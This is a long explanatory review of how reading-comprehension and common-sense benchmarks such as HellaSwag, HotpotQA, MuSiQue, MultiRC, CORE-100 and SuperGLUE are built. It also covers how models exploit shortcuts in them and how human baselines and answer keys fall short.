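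In tests by Chizhov and colleagues, removing the question from HellaSwag items lowered scores by 7 to 36 points, depending on the model and method. When models saw all four endings at once and picked one, Qwen 2.5 32B fell from 92% to 70% without the question, and OLMo 2 32B fell from 86% to 50%. HellaSwag therefore does test whether a model can connect an ending to a situation, but a large part of the score comes from something else. This is a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the question plays no decisive part in about 68% of cases.

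Memorization might explain some of that part. The team think it is not the main cause, since models also often repeated wrong answers, which they would not have learned from an answer key. This argument is persuasive for the small models but much less so for Qwen 2.5 32B, because nearly all the answers that model repeated were right.

The team also released GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset of 1,525 questions. They removed items with the faults that Claude had found, items whose endings differed too much in length, and items that at least seven of their ten models could answer without seeing the question. Larger models scored higher on the subset than on the full set, and smaller models scored lower. Without the question, the smaller models fell below chance. That drop was partly guaranteed, because the team had removed items that these same models could answer that way. Testing a model that took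 no part in the filtering would be a fairer way to check whether the cleaning worked.

### When an obvious cue points the wrong way

In February 2026, a question spread across social media about whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The four chat assistants in the original post all recommended walking, but the car has to be there too, which is not stated in the question.

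The natural way to test for this failure is to collect similar questions and count the right answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, object that "drive" is ambiguous evidence. A model may say it because it has registered that the car must come along, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any such question. To separate the two, they also ask about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, when walking is fine. They measure the difference:

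selectivity = share choosing "drive" when the car is needed − share choosing "drive" when it is not

A model that always outputs "drive" gets full marks on the original question, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. Scoring Winograd schemas by pair follows the same reasoning.

One experiment varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models preferred walking. Every model's preference for walking faded smoothly with distance, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance would have made no difference to a model that understood that the car has to be at the car wash. Needing the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. Six of the models recommended walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly recommended driving to the car wash at every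 distance, but mainly because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

In a broader set of 500 prompts, such failures were common when an object, like the car, had to be at the destination. Fourteen models averaged only 61.5% on these questions, compared with 84.2% on all the questions with a hidden requirement. They averaged 91.0% when the obvious choice was physically impossible and 83.9% when a shop did not offer the service.

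The two versions of a question in that set often differed in more than the requirement, so Li and colleagues built a stricter set, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a word or two. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry, changes the sensible choice. Five people rated each version, and the team kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version. Ten models then answered each question seven times, choosing between two options.

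| Test-taker | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it does not | Average of the two | Right when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 90.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 80.5% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 70.5% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 90.2% | 93.3% | not reported |

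All ten models did better when the requirement applied than when it did not, so the usual way of scoring overstates each model's performance. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it acted on one that was absent. It ranks first of the ten on the first column alone and fourth on the average.

The paper's conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem is too sweeping for the models in its own results, which date from July 2026. On items where an object must be present, four of the ten models scored at least 96%, and two of those scored 100%. The best models' remaining errors are mostly excessive caution, and DeepSeek V4 Pro shows hardly more of it than the human raters. The last column is also based on only 16 scenarios.

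Kwon's team supplied the missing premise without comparing its effect to that of irrelevant text, and CORE-100 makes that comparison. One version of each question adds a clause stating the requirement, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. Another adds an irrelevant clause of the same length, such as one about the couch's grey cover. The relevant clause raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one did, so the missing premise was part of the problem for that model. The strongest models gained little because their accuracy was already near the maximum.

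General advice helped much less. The team tried three prompts, such as an instruction to list the necessary conditions first, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 4 points. Automatic marking can go wrong in the same way as the models' answers. When GPT-5.4 was given the hidden requirement and asked to mark responses, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the requirement did not apply.

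### How far people agree

An answer key for common-sense questions assumes that people share the same common sense. To test this assumption for QuAIL, two volunteers answered 180 questions, and their choices were compared with those of the question writers. Agreement was 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is not high for questions with an official right answer.

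Much of the disagreement apparently arose because the volunteers did not know how much they were supposed to guess. When they saw all the questions together, they often answered "not enough information" where the writers had expected an inference, and agreement on the unanswerable questions was only 0.25. It rose to 0.83 when Rogers and colleagues removed the questions that required world knowledge. When the volunteers saw only world-knowledge questions, agreement about what characters believed rose from 0.62 to 0.85. But agreement about how long events last was only 0.32 in the mixed test and 0.37 in the world-knowledge test, so people may simply have different ideas about it.

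The other benchmarks report human scores above 90, but these were measured after items that people found doubtful had been dropped or repaired. ReCoRD's test set contains only items that two workers had answered correctly before a third set the human score. On HellaSwag's video questions, people at first picked the real ending only 60% of the time. They reached 94% after the team replaced wrong endings that seemed realistic and kept the questions with the most agreement. The 94% therefore measures how people do on questions selected for agreement, and it doesn't show how much of everyday knowledge people agree about.

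CORE-100 reports excluding 41 of its 141 candidate scenarios from the final set. Some of the recorded reasons show how limited agreement about common sense is. One scenario assumed that a jewellery shop would not replace a watch battery, but many do. Another wrongly assumed that household bleach is no use in a swimming pool. A third depended on the rules for passport appointments at post offices. The raters did not know these rules, so they chose to walk there however the team worded the scenario.

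## Questions built to require combining several sentences

A text can contain everything a reader needs without stating the answer in any one sentence. The question about what Maria hung by the stove is a small example, and some benchmarks consist entirely of such questions. One of the best known is a set of 112,779 questions on Wikipedia articles, which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *HotpotQA*. It shows most of the ways in which facts from different places can combine:

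| How the facts combine | Question | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain | Which team does the most valuable player of a 2015 basketball tournament play for? | Find the player's name (Buddy Hield) in one paragraph, then his team in another |
| Checking several conditions | Which former Pittsburgh Pirate had the nickname "The Cobra"? | Find someone who is on the list of Pirates and also has the nickname |
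| Counting and comparing | Did the bands LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members? | Count the names in each paragraph and compare the totals |
| Ordering events | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | Find both dates and pick the earlier |
| Subtracting | How many years after Mother Love Bone formed did its singer die? | Take 1987, from one paragraph, away from 1990, from another |

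The last question is made up for this table, but both dates come from a pair of paragraphs in the dataset.

Questions of the first kind are the standard multi-hop questions. Hield is the "bridge" entity that links the two paragraphs, and a reader must identify him before looking up his team. In a comparison question, the reader can look up the two facts in either order and needs both only for the final step.

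### Checking that one sentence is not enough

The makers of *MCTest* did not check whether the questions that their writers marked as needing several sentences really did. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, made this check part of building a dataset. Their benchmark, MultiRC, uses 871 paragraphs from seven kinds of text, including news, school science books and fiction. They built it in five steps:

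1. Five paid workers read each paragraph and write questions, each with an answer and a list of the sentences needed to reach it.
2. The team drops questions that need fewer than two or more than four sentences.
3. Other workers see a question with only one of the listed sentences and report whether they can answer it. If most of them can do so for any of the sentences, the team drops the question.
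4. Three workers write as many right and wrong answer options as they can think of.
5. Three more workers answer the questions and report errors.

Of the 9,872 questions, 5,825 counted as needing several sentences to answer. One paragraph summarizes a film in which Mary finds a bleeding man impaled on her jeep and hits him with a golf club. The news later identifies the missing man as Timothy Emser, who turns out to have survived and is stalking her. The question is who is stalking Mary, and both "Timothy" and "The man she hit" are correct.

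Any number of options can be right, so a system has to judge each one separately and can't find the answer by elimination. The score is an F1 in which precision is the share of chosen options that are right, and recall is the share of right options that the system chose. People scored 86.4 on one part of the dataset and 84.3 on another, while a simple program that used word overlap and text length scored about 66 on both.

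That program did hardly better than choosing every option. On average, 2.58 of the 5.44 options per question are right, so choosing them all gives a precision of about 47%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 64. Khashabi and colleagues compared the program with tossing a coin for each option, which scores only 44 to 47 and so makes the program look better than it is.

Khashabi's team also applied the one-sentence check to about 60 *MCTest* questions that the writers had marked as needing several sentences. Workers could answer about half of them from one sentence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *MCTest*, because the team tried every sentence in those stories but, for MultiRC, only the sentences that the question's writer had listed. A MultiRC question could therefore pass even if another sentence in the paragraph gave the answer. The workers also did not see the answer options, which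 sometimes make guessing easier.

### HotpotQA and models that read one paragraph at a time

For most HotpotQA questions, workers saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, one linking to the other, and wrote a question that needed both. For comparison questions, they saw two articles from the same list, such as a list of the highest mountains. In the version most like a reading test, a system receives the two paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, which a search program picks because they share words with the question.

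Yang and colleagues kept easy questions out of the test set by excluding those from workers who often wrote questions answerable from one paragraph, and those their own model answered correctly and with confidence. "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article on Iron Maiden alone, so they also had workers write some yes-or-no questions, such as whether the two bands come from the same country. They judged that only 6 of 100 sampled test questions could be answered from one paragraph. People scored 91.4 F1, and the team's model scored 59.0.

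A year later, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested how well a system could do without combining paragraphs. Their version of BERT reads the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately, so it cannot use a fact from one paragraph to interpret another. For each paragraph, it proposes an answer and estimates the probability that the paragraph contains no answer. It then gives the answer from the paragraph it rates most likely to contain one.

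This model scored 67.1 F1, while the best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8 on a different set of held-out questions. A system's score on HotpotQA was therefore almost no evidence that it could follow a chain of reasoning.

One of the questions shows how the model could succeed. It asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Lomako reserve, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was set up to protect. The intended route has two steps:

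1. One paragraph explains that the reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo.
2. Another explains that people formerly called the bonobo the "pygmy chimpanzee".

But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it includes the words "formerly called". A system that looks for an animal's former name will find "pygmy chimpanzee" without reading anything about the reserve. It can skip the first step by matching the type of answer the question asks for.

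To test how much this kind of matching could explain, Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word. One question became "What is the former name", which indicates the type of answer but doesn't mention the animal or the reserve. The model still scored 52.1 F1 on these shortened questions.

People could also skip a step. The team gave 200 chain questions to graduate students in language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.4 F1. Another group saw nine, including the one with the answer but not the one needed for the other step, and scored 82.1.

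Min's team then sorted 100 chain questions by what a reader needed in order to answer them from the ten paragraphs:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than one step needed | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a professor? The distractors include other universities. |
| Weak distractors | 35% | What government position did the actress from a certain film hold? Only one paragraph is about an actress with such a position. |
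| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? The company had one founder, so the rest of the description is unnecessary. |
| Not a compound question | 8% | When did the band Poison release a certain album? One sentence gives the date. |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. Yang and colleagues' estimate of 6% is much lower, probably because they classified questions by the reasoning their wording calls for, while Min and colleagues looked for any route to the answer in the paragraphs supplied. Questions with weak distractors may need both steps when the text mentions, for example, many actresses with government positions, but questions with redundant evidence need only one step whatever the distractors.

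Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. Under the team's rules, 45% needed both paragraphs, 36% might need both, and 17% needed only one. One question that needed only one paragraph was which of two writers was from England, the same kind as the Iron Maiden question that Yang and colleagues had tried to avoid. The one-paragraph model scored 70.5 F1 on questions that needed one paragraph and 54.5 on those that needed two. The lower score is close to chance because most questions that need two paragraphs have only two possible answers.

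About three-quarters of the questions Yang's team collected were chains, and one-quarter were comparisons. If the test set has the same mix, roughly 32% or more of its questions really need both paragraphs (0.75 × 27% + 0.25 × 45%). Including the comparisons that might need both raises the estimate to about 41%.

Choosing better distractors only partly fixes the problem. When Min and colleagues replaced the original eight with paragraphs that their model mistook for ones containing the answer, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained it on questions with the new kind of distractor, it scored 60.1, still without combining paragraphs. Restricting the distractors to the right type, such as people for a question about a person, made little further difference, and the retrained model scored 58.4.

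### Building the question from its steps

MuSiQue, a dataset released in 2022, builds multi-hop questions from existing single-step questions instead of asking workers to invent them for a pair of paragraphs. It joins questions when the answer to one appears in the wording of another. The bonobo question could be built this way from "Which animal's habitat does the Lomako reserve protect?" and "What was the bonobo formerly called?" Replacing "the bonobo" with a description taken from the first question gives the two-step version.

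Joining two questions does not guarantee that answering the second depends on answering the first. To test this, the team hid the linking name, which turns the second question into "What was ____ formerly called?", and had a trained model try to answer it from the paragraphs. They discarded the combination if the model succeeded. The bonobo question would probably fail this check if it came with HotpotQA's ten paragraphs. The team also checked that the first question could not be answered without the text.

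Two other measures made shortcuts harder. The makers kept single-step questions from the training set out of the test set, so that a model could not answer part of a chain from memory. They also drew the distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, which makes them plausible places to look for an answer. The finished set has about 25,000 questions with two to four steps.

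To compare MuSiQue with HotpotQA, the team trained models on similar numbers of questions from each and had the same group of workers answer 125 questions from each. The scores are F1:

| Test-taker | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Best model, all paragraphs | 74.9 | 49.8 |
| Model that answers from one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 4.6 |

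The gap between people and the best model grew from about 10 points to 28 on MuSiQue. People also scored 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue, so blocking shortcuts doesn't explain the whole drop in the models' scores. The one-paragraph model's score halved, which is better evidence that the shortcuts were blocked. Without the check for disconnected steps, that model scored 59.2. When training and test questions could overlap, it scored 85.1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but no question scored 69.5.

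Filtering questions with a model can leave ones that are hard only for that kind of model, as may have happened with WinoGrande. The team therefore also tested an older type of neural network that was not used in the filtering. It scored 51.0 on HotpotQA and 13.6 on MuSiQue, so MuSiQue's questions were also hard for a different kind of model.

How scores change with the number of steps gives another hint about how the models worked. One system, which split each question into steps and answered them in turn, scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. If each step succeeds with the same probability p, a question with n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A score of 57.9 on two steps gives p ≈ 0.76, which predicts about 44 on three steps and 34 on four. The actual scores roughly follow this pattern. Another model, which read everything and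 produced an answer directly, scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. It may not have been following the steps, although the longer questions may also have been easier in other ways.

A second version of MuSiQue pairs each question with an unanswerable version, made by removing a paragraph needed for one of the steps. A system gets credit only if it answers the original correctly and recognises that the other version has no answer. A system that jumps straight to the last step will give the same answer to both and fail the pair. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 under ordinary scoring to 2.3 under paired scoring, while the score of the best model with access to all the paragraphs fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Paired scoring, which follows the same principle as scoring Winograd schemas by pair, was far more effective than HotpotQA's improved distractors.

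### What a long document adds

HotpotQA's ten paragraphs fit on a few pages. A book-length text makes a question harder in two ways that have little to do with inference. A system has to find the relevant sentences among thousands of others, and it has to retain a detail from one chapter until it can combine it with a detail from another. If it misses one of the facts, it gives a wrong answer even if it could easily have combined them.

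HELM Long Context, Mai and Attia's 2025 comparison of models, shows how hard these causes are to separate. Mai and Attia used SQuAD questions, most of which need one passage, and HotpotQA questions, which are supposed to need two. They placed the passages among others from the same dataset, in inputs of about 128,000 words. One HotpotQA item asks where the pub run by Mick Carter, a soap-opera character, is. Document 170 identifies him as landlord of the Queen Victoria, and document 252 gives the pub's address. The input has more than a thousand other documents.

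All eleven models did worse on HotpotQA, by 14 to 30 points. That might seem to show that they were weak at combining facts. But a two-passage question also requires two successful searches. If a model finds and uses a single passage 88% of the time, it should find two unrelated passages about 0.88 × 0.88, or 77%, of the time. The last column of this table applies the calculation to six of the models:

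| Model | SQuAD | HotpotQA | SQuAD score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 64% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85% | 55% | 72% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68% | 47% | 46% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56% | 41% | 31% |

For all of the eleven models except Gemini 2.0 Flash, the HotpotQA score is within ten points of this prediction. With only 100 questions per test, differences of that size could be chance, so the extra search could account for most of the drop. The calculation is crude, since many HotpotQA questions do not need the second passage and a model may have already learned the answer from Wikipedia.

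Two details of the test may also have lowered the scores. The prompt required models to output only the answer, so they could not write down the result of the first step before taking the second. The scoring program compared the output with the text of the reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could lose credit.

A better way to isolate the effect of length is to ask the same question with and without the irrelevant text. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) did this in *One Thousand and One Pairs* as part of their work on NoCha, a test based on whole novels. They recruited people who had recently read a novel, usually one published in 2023 or 2024, to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false. A model receives the whole book, averaging 127,000 tokens, and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing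 scores 25%.

One true claim is that Emily, a woman who disappeared in 1966, was pregnant with John's child. The chapters set in 1966 leave open which of two men is the father. Much later, in the present day, John tells a woman named Annie that he is her grandfather, and Annie's mother was Emily's baby. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim because the book never states who the father is.

GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of the pairs right. It judged about 77% of single claims correctly, about 20 points below people, who judged 97.4% correctly in a sample of 152.

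For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book someone would need in order to check the claims. Average accuracy across six models was 59.8% when one or two sentences were enough, 47.6% when a longer passage was needed, and 41.6% when the whole book was needed. The input was always a full novel, so having to combine more of it apparently made claims harder to check. But the models also failed about 40% of the pairs that needed only one or two sentences.

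The experiment on length used four collections of short stories. Models judged the same claims with either the relevant story (about 21,000 tokens on average) or the entire collection (about 129,000). The claims required the same inference in both conditions, but Claude 3 Opus scored up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection. Three other models' scores also fell substantially, though by less, while two Gemini models' scores were fairly stable. No model did well even with the story alone, so both length and inference caused errors.

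Those models are from 2024, but input length affected later ones too. *Context Rot*, a report from Chroma, which sells search software for AI systems, found that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

Book-length tests tend to be small because it is expensive to have people read and annotate novels, as Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues point out in *Too Long, Didn't Model*. Epoch AI describes one test, Fiction.liveBench, that requires following the order of events and what characters know. It has only 36 questions, so one more right answer raises a model's score by almost three percentage points.

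*SagaScale* (2026) avoids this cost by having a program produce the questions from outside sources such as Wikipedia pages. Its English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, about twice as long as NoCha's. Most of the 12 models tested struggled with such lengths, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Models could do much better with the full novel than with excerpts from a single search, though letting them search repeatedly closed much of the gap. The questions were the same each time, so a low score with a single search partly reflects what the search missed. A model may also score well because it learned the plot from the same Wikipedia pages during training. NoCha uses new novels to reduce that risk.

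## Evidence from human readers

A benchmark's builders usually decide which abilities its questions require, and other readers can check their judgment. Researchers have asked people to label the skills each finished question requires. They have also had people take the tests to find out what score a competent reader gets.

### Labelling the skills a question needs

In the CNN questions, a system fills in a name missing from a news summary. The questions were meant to require drawing on a whole article. Chen and colleagues read 100 of them, assigned each to the first category below that fit, and counted how many their two systems got right. One system was a classifier that used simple features, such as how often a name occurs, and the other was a neural network.

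| What the reader needs | Questions | Classifier right | Neural network right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words around the name in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One sentence that rephrases the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| A partial clue, such as a few shared words | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No sure answer, because of coreference errors in the data | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| No sure answer, because the question is ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |

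Only two questions required information from several sentences. Even allowing for the small sample, the true share is unlikely to be above 7%. The neural network got 69 of the 73 questions in the first three rows right, and most of its lead over the classifier came from the paraphrase questions. A high score on the CNN questions is therefore decent evidence that a system can match differently worded sentences, but almost no evidence that it can do multi-sentence inference. The questions hardly test coreference either, because software had already given all mentions of the same person a single marker.

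Sorting each question into one category hides the fact that many need several skills at once. Sugawara, Yokono and Aizawa (2017), in *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension*, drew up a list of ten skills and let annotators give a question as many labels as it needed. They explain the labels with a story in which John's sister is named Sylvia, and John is annoyed because his sister ate his cake:

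- "Why was John annoyed?" (because his sister ate his cake) needs only the causal link.
- "Why was John irritated?", with the same answer, also needs the knowledge that "irritated" means much the same as "annoyed".
- If the answer is "because Sylvia ate his cake", the reader also has to work out that Sylvia and "his sister" are the same person.

Two annotators labelled 320 questions about the children's stories in *MCTest* and agreed 85% of the time on a sample of 32. They marked coreference as necessary for 63.8% of the questions and common sense for 41.9%. About 61% needed more than one skill.

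Later that year, Sugawara, Kido and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension*, extended the list to 13 skills and applied it to 100 questions from each of six datasets. Four annotators saw the text, the question and the right answer, picked out the sentences a reader would need, and then chose the skills. These are the results for SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia articles, and for *MCTest*:

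| Skill | What it covers | SQuAD | *MCTest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tracking | Keeping several things or groups in mind | 3% | 6% |
| Mathematical reasoning | Counting and calculating | 0% | 4% |
| Coreference resolution | Linking expressions for the same thing | 13% | 49% |
| Logical reasoning | Conditions, negation, words like "all" | 0% | 2% |
| Analogy | Metaphor and similar figures of speech | 0% | 0% |
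| Causal relation | Causes marked by words like "because" | 0% | 6% |
| Spatiotemporal relation | Where and when things happen | 2% | 9% |
| Ellipsis | Filling in omitted words | 3% | 4% |
| Bridging | Inference from grammar and word meaning, such as synonyms | 42% | 26% |
| Elaboration | Inference from general knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| Meta-knowledge | Knowledge about texts, such as what a main character is | 0% | 1% |
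| Clause relation | Following complex sentences | 28% | 40% |
| Punctuation | Brackets, quotation marks and so on | 24% | 1% |

Of these skills, bridging is closest to paraphrase and elaboration is closest to common sense. Coreference matters far more in *MCTest*'s stories than in SQuAD's encyclopedia articles. The SQuAD figure is also consistent with the low estimate given by the dataset's creators. 27% of the SQuAD questions and 18% of the *MCTest* questions needed none of the 13 skills.

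The two studies disagree about *MCTest*. Coreference fell from 63.8% in the first study to 49% in the second, more than sample size can easily explain. Common sense fell from 41.9% to 8%, mainly, it seems, because the first study counted knowledge of synonyms ("annoyed" and "irritated") as common sense and the second counted it as bridging. Whether *MCTest* is largely a test of common sense therefore depends on how researchers separate common sense from paraphrase.

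Agreement among the four annotators was 90.1% on 62 questions, which is probably less impressive than it sounds. An average question needed about two of the 13 skills, so most skills were left unmarked. If the figure counts each skill separately, two annotators who each picked about two skills per question at random would agree about 75% of the time.

### Whether hard texts make hard questions

Sugawara's team doubted that texts that are hard to read also have hard questions, and compared two examples. A SQuAD passage explains that "Baptized Members" of the United Methodist Church are those baptized as children who have not since professed their faith. The question repeats this definition almost word for word and asks for the term. In an MCTest story, Sara wants to play on a baseball team but has never swung a bat, so her father gives her one and they go to the park to practise. To answer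 the question "Why was Sara practicing?", a reader has to connect several sentences.

To measure how hard a text is to read, the team used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The story about Maria's umbrella has 12 words per sentence and 1.25 syllables per word, which gives a grade of 3.8. The formula doesn't measure how hard it is to work out what "it" refers to. The sentences readers needed to answer the questions averaged grade 3.6 in *MCTest* and 14.7 in SQuAD, yet the *MCTest* questions required slightly more skills on average (1.56 against 1.28).

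Across all six datasets, the correlation between grade level and the number of skills a question required was 0.34, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Sugawara and colleagues call this weak and conclude that easy texts can have difficult questions. The examples support that conclusion, but 0.34 still indicates some relation. The number of skills is also a crude measure of difficulty. In the earlier *MCTest* study, one system's accuracy was about 67% on questions that required one, two or three skills, and 52% on those that required four.

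The six datasets also differed in who wrote the questions and how, which could hide an effect of the text. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) removed that problem by having workers from one pool write all 4,340 multiple-choice questions, 620 for each of seven sources ranging from *MCTest* stories to graduate admission exams. For half of the questions, the workers immediately saw whether a language model answered correctly, and earned a bonus if it did not. The team defined difficulty as human accuracy minus the average accuracy of eight other models.

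Difficulty had almost no correlation with passage length (0.01) and a very slight negative correlation with grade level (−0.08). On questions where checkers agreed with the writer, the gap between people and models was largest for the children's stories, at 21.1 points, compared with 14.8 for the graduate exams. The models scored lower on the stories (74.7%) than on the exams (78.5%), while people scored slightly higher.

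Subtracting the models' accuracy from people's overlooks the difficulty of a passage that lowers both equally. However, the team found similar results using human accuracy alone. The kind of text did affect the kind of question. Technical passages led to more questions about logic, while opinion pieces and novels led to more about the author's attitude or the passage as a whole. Benchmark builders therefore have good reason to choose varied texts, but little reason to choose hard ones.

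### Why a label may not apply to a machine

The labels describe how a person would answer a question, and a system may reach the answer another way. One of the *MCTest* stories says that Sally's favourite activity was "walking in the woods because she enjoyed nature". The question is why Sally likes walking in the woods, and the answer is that she likes nature. The annotation lists three skills: linking "she" to Sally, following "because", and knowing that enjoying something means liking it. But a program that searches the story for "walking in the woods" and looks at the nearby words will find "nature" without using any of these skills.

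The first *MCTest* study gives direct evidence that a program can answer questions without the skills they are labelled as needing. Sugawara and colleagues tested a simple program that relies on shared words and the distances between them, and cannot resolve pronouns. It correctly answered 50.9% of all the questions, 59.6% of the 47 labelled as needing only coreference, and 60% of the 20 labelled as needing only common sense. These groups are small, but if the labels described what a machine has to do, the program should have scored close to the chance level of 25% on them.

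A better system, which did have a coreference component, scored 66.0% on the same 47 questions. It beat the simple program by only 6 points on these questions, compared with 15 points overall, which casts doubt on the researchers' view that the score was a sign that the component worked.

The 2022 study also suggests that a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. Questions about numbers, logic, and space or time were more common among those with a large gap between human and model accuracy. When the team ranked the questions by human accuracy instead, no type was significantly harder than the others.

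Labelling by hand is also slow, and researchers have begun to use language models instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced 18 rubrics for rating how much an item demands of different abilities and kinds of knowledge. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose small subsets of large benchmarks, had GPT-4o rate every item from 0 to 5 on scales such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and customary knowledge. A rater would presumably give the question of why Tom's hair was dry some points for customary knowledge and none for quantitative reasoning. With ratings for enough items, researchers can describe what a benchmark demands and what levels of demand a given system can meet. They can also train a program, called an assessor, to predict whether the system will get a new item right.

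These scales are too coarse to separate the abilities used in reading. *Scales++* lists 16 scales, none specific to coreference or paraphrase, so both would presumably fall under "verbal comprehension". Accurate predictions also would not prove that a system uses the rated abilities. Suppose that items with low ratings tend to repeat the words of the passage and items with high ratings do not. A system that only matches words will then fail mostly on highly rated items, and an assessor will predict its results well even though the system does not use the rated abilities to get its answers.

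### Human scores as a yardstick

Having people take a test avoids the need to guess which skills it requires. Their score is supposed to show how well a competent reader does, and systems that exceed it are often described as better than humans. In early 2021, for example, Microsoft's DeBERTa model topped the SuperGLUE ranking with a score of 90.3, above the human baseline of 89.8. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that this was an average and that people might still be ahead on individual tasks. By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to 8th place on SuperGLUE and 30th on SQuAD 2.0.

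*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers obtained those baselines. The table covers five SuperGLUE tasks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, RTE is a natural language inference task, and WiC involves deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The last column gives the best score among the five leading systems.

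| Task | Test items that people answered | How their answers were combined | Hourly pay | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of five | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of five | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Average of individuals | Not given | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC | All 166 | Majority of four | Not given | 81.8 | 89.6 |
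| ReCoRD | All 10,000 | One person's answer | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |

On BoolQ, people answered 100 items, 3% of those the systems answered. Their score of 89 has a margin of error of about six points, so the systems' lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance.

The human scores also measure different things, because some are based on a group's majority vote and others average the scores of individuals. A majority-vote score can be much higher. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right 94% of the time. People still beat the systems on WiC, even though its human score is an average.

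The SQuAD 1.1 scoring rule puts people at a disadvantage. One worker's answer represents human performance and is compared only with the other workers' answers, while a system gets credit for matching any worker's answer. The workers earned $9 an hour, and their instructions suggested spending two minutes on five questions. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay also reduced the human scores, especially on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but their paper doesn't include a repeat of the ReCoRD test with better-paid workers, and the well-paid BoolQ workers also scored lower than the systems.

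A more serious problem is that some of the official answers are wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". In a MultiRC item about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" counts as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. Another passage gives an art collector's age at death as 81, but "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" count as right and "81" as wrong.

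A careful reader loses points on such items, but a system may not. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a yes-or-no test are wrong. Someone who always answers correctly scores 90%. A system trained on thousands of items from the same source may have picked up the habits behind the errors. If it gets 95% of the sound items right and reproduces 80% of the wrong answers, it scores:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.935

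That is above the human score, even though the system reads less well.

Declerck's team searched for errors in tasks where people had done suspiciously badly, and did not measure how common those errors were. Some of their corrections are debatable. They say, for example, that "in most Pacific countries there are very few women in parliament" does not entail that women are poorly represented in parliament, but many readers would disagree.

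The team found this kind of disagreement when it gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language technology conference. One item asks whether "line" means the same in "the line was dead", said of a phone call, and in "a dedicated line". The official answer is yes, but 14 of the 25 said no, and more pay or practice would not resolve that kind of disagreement.

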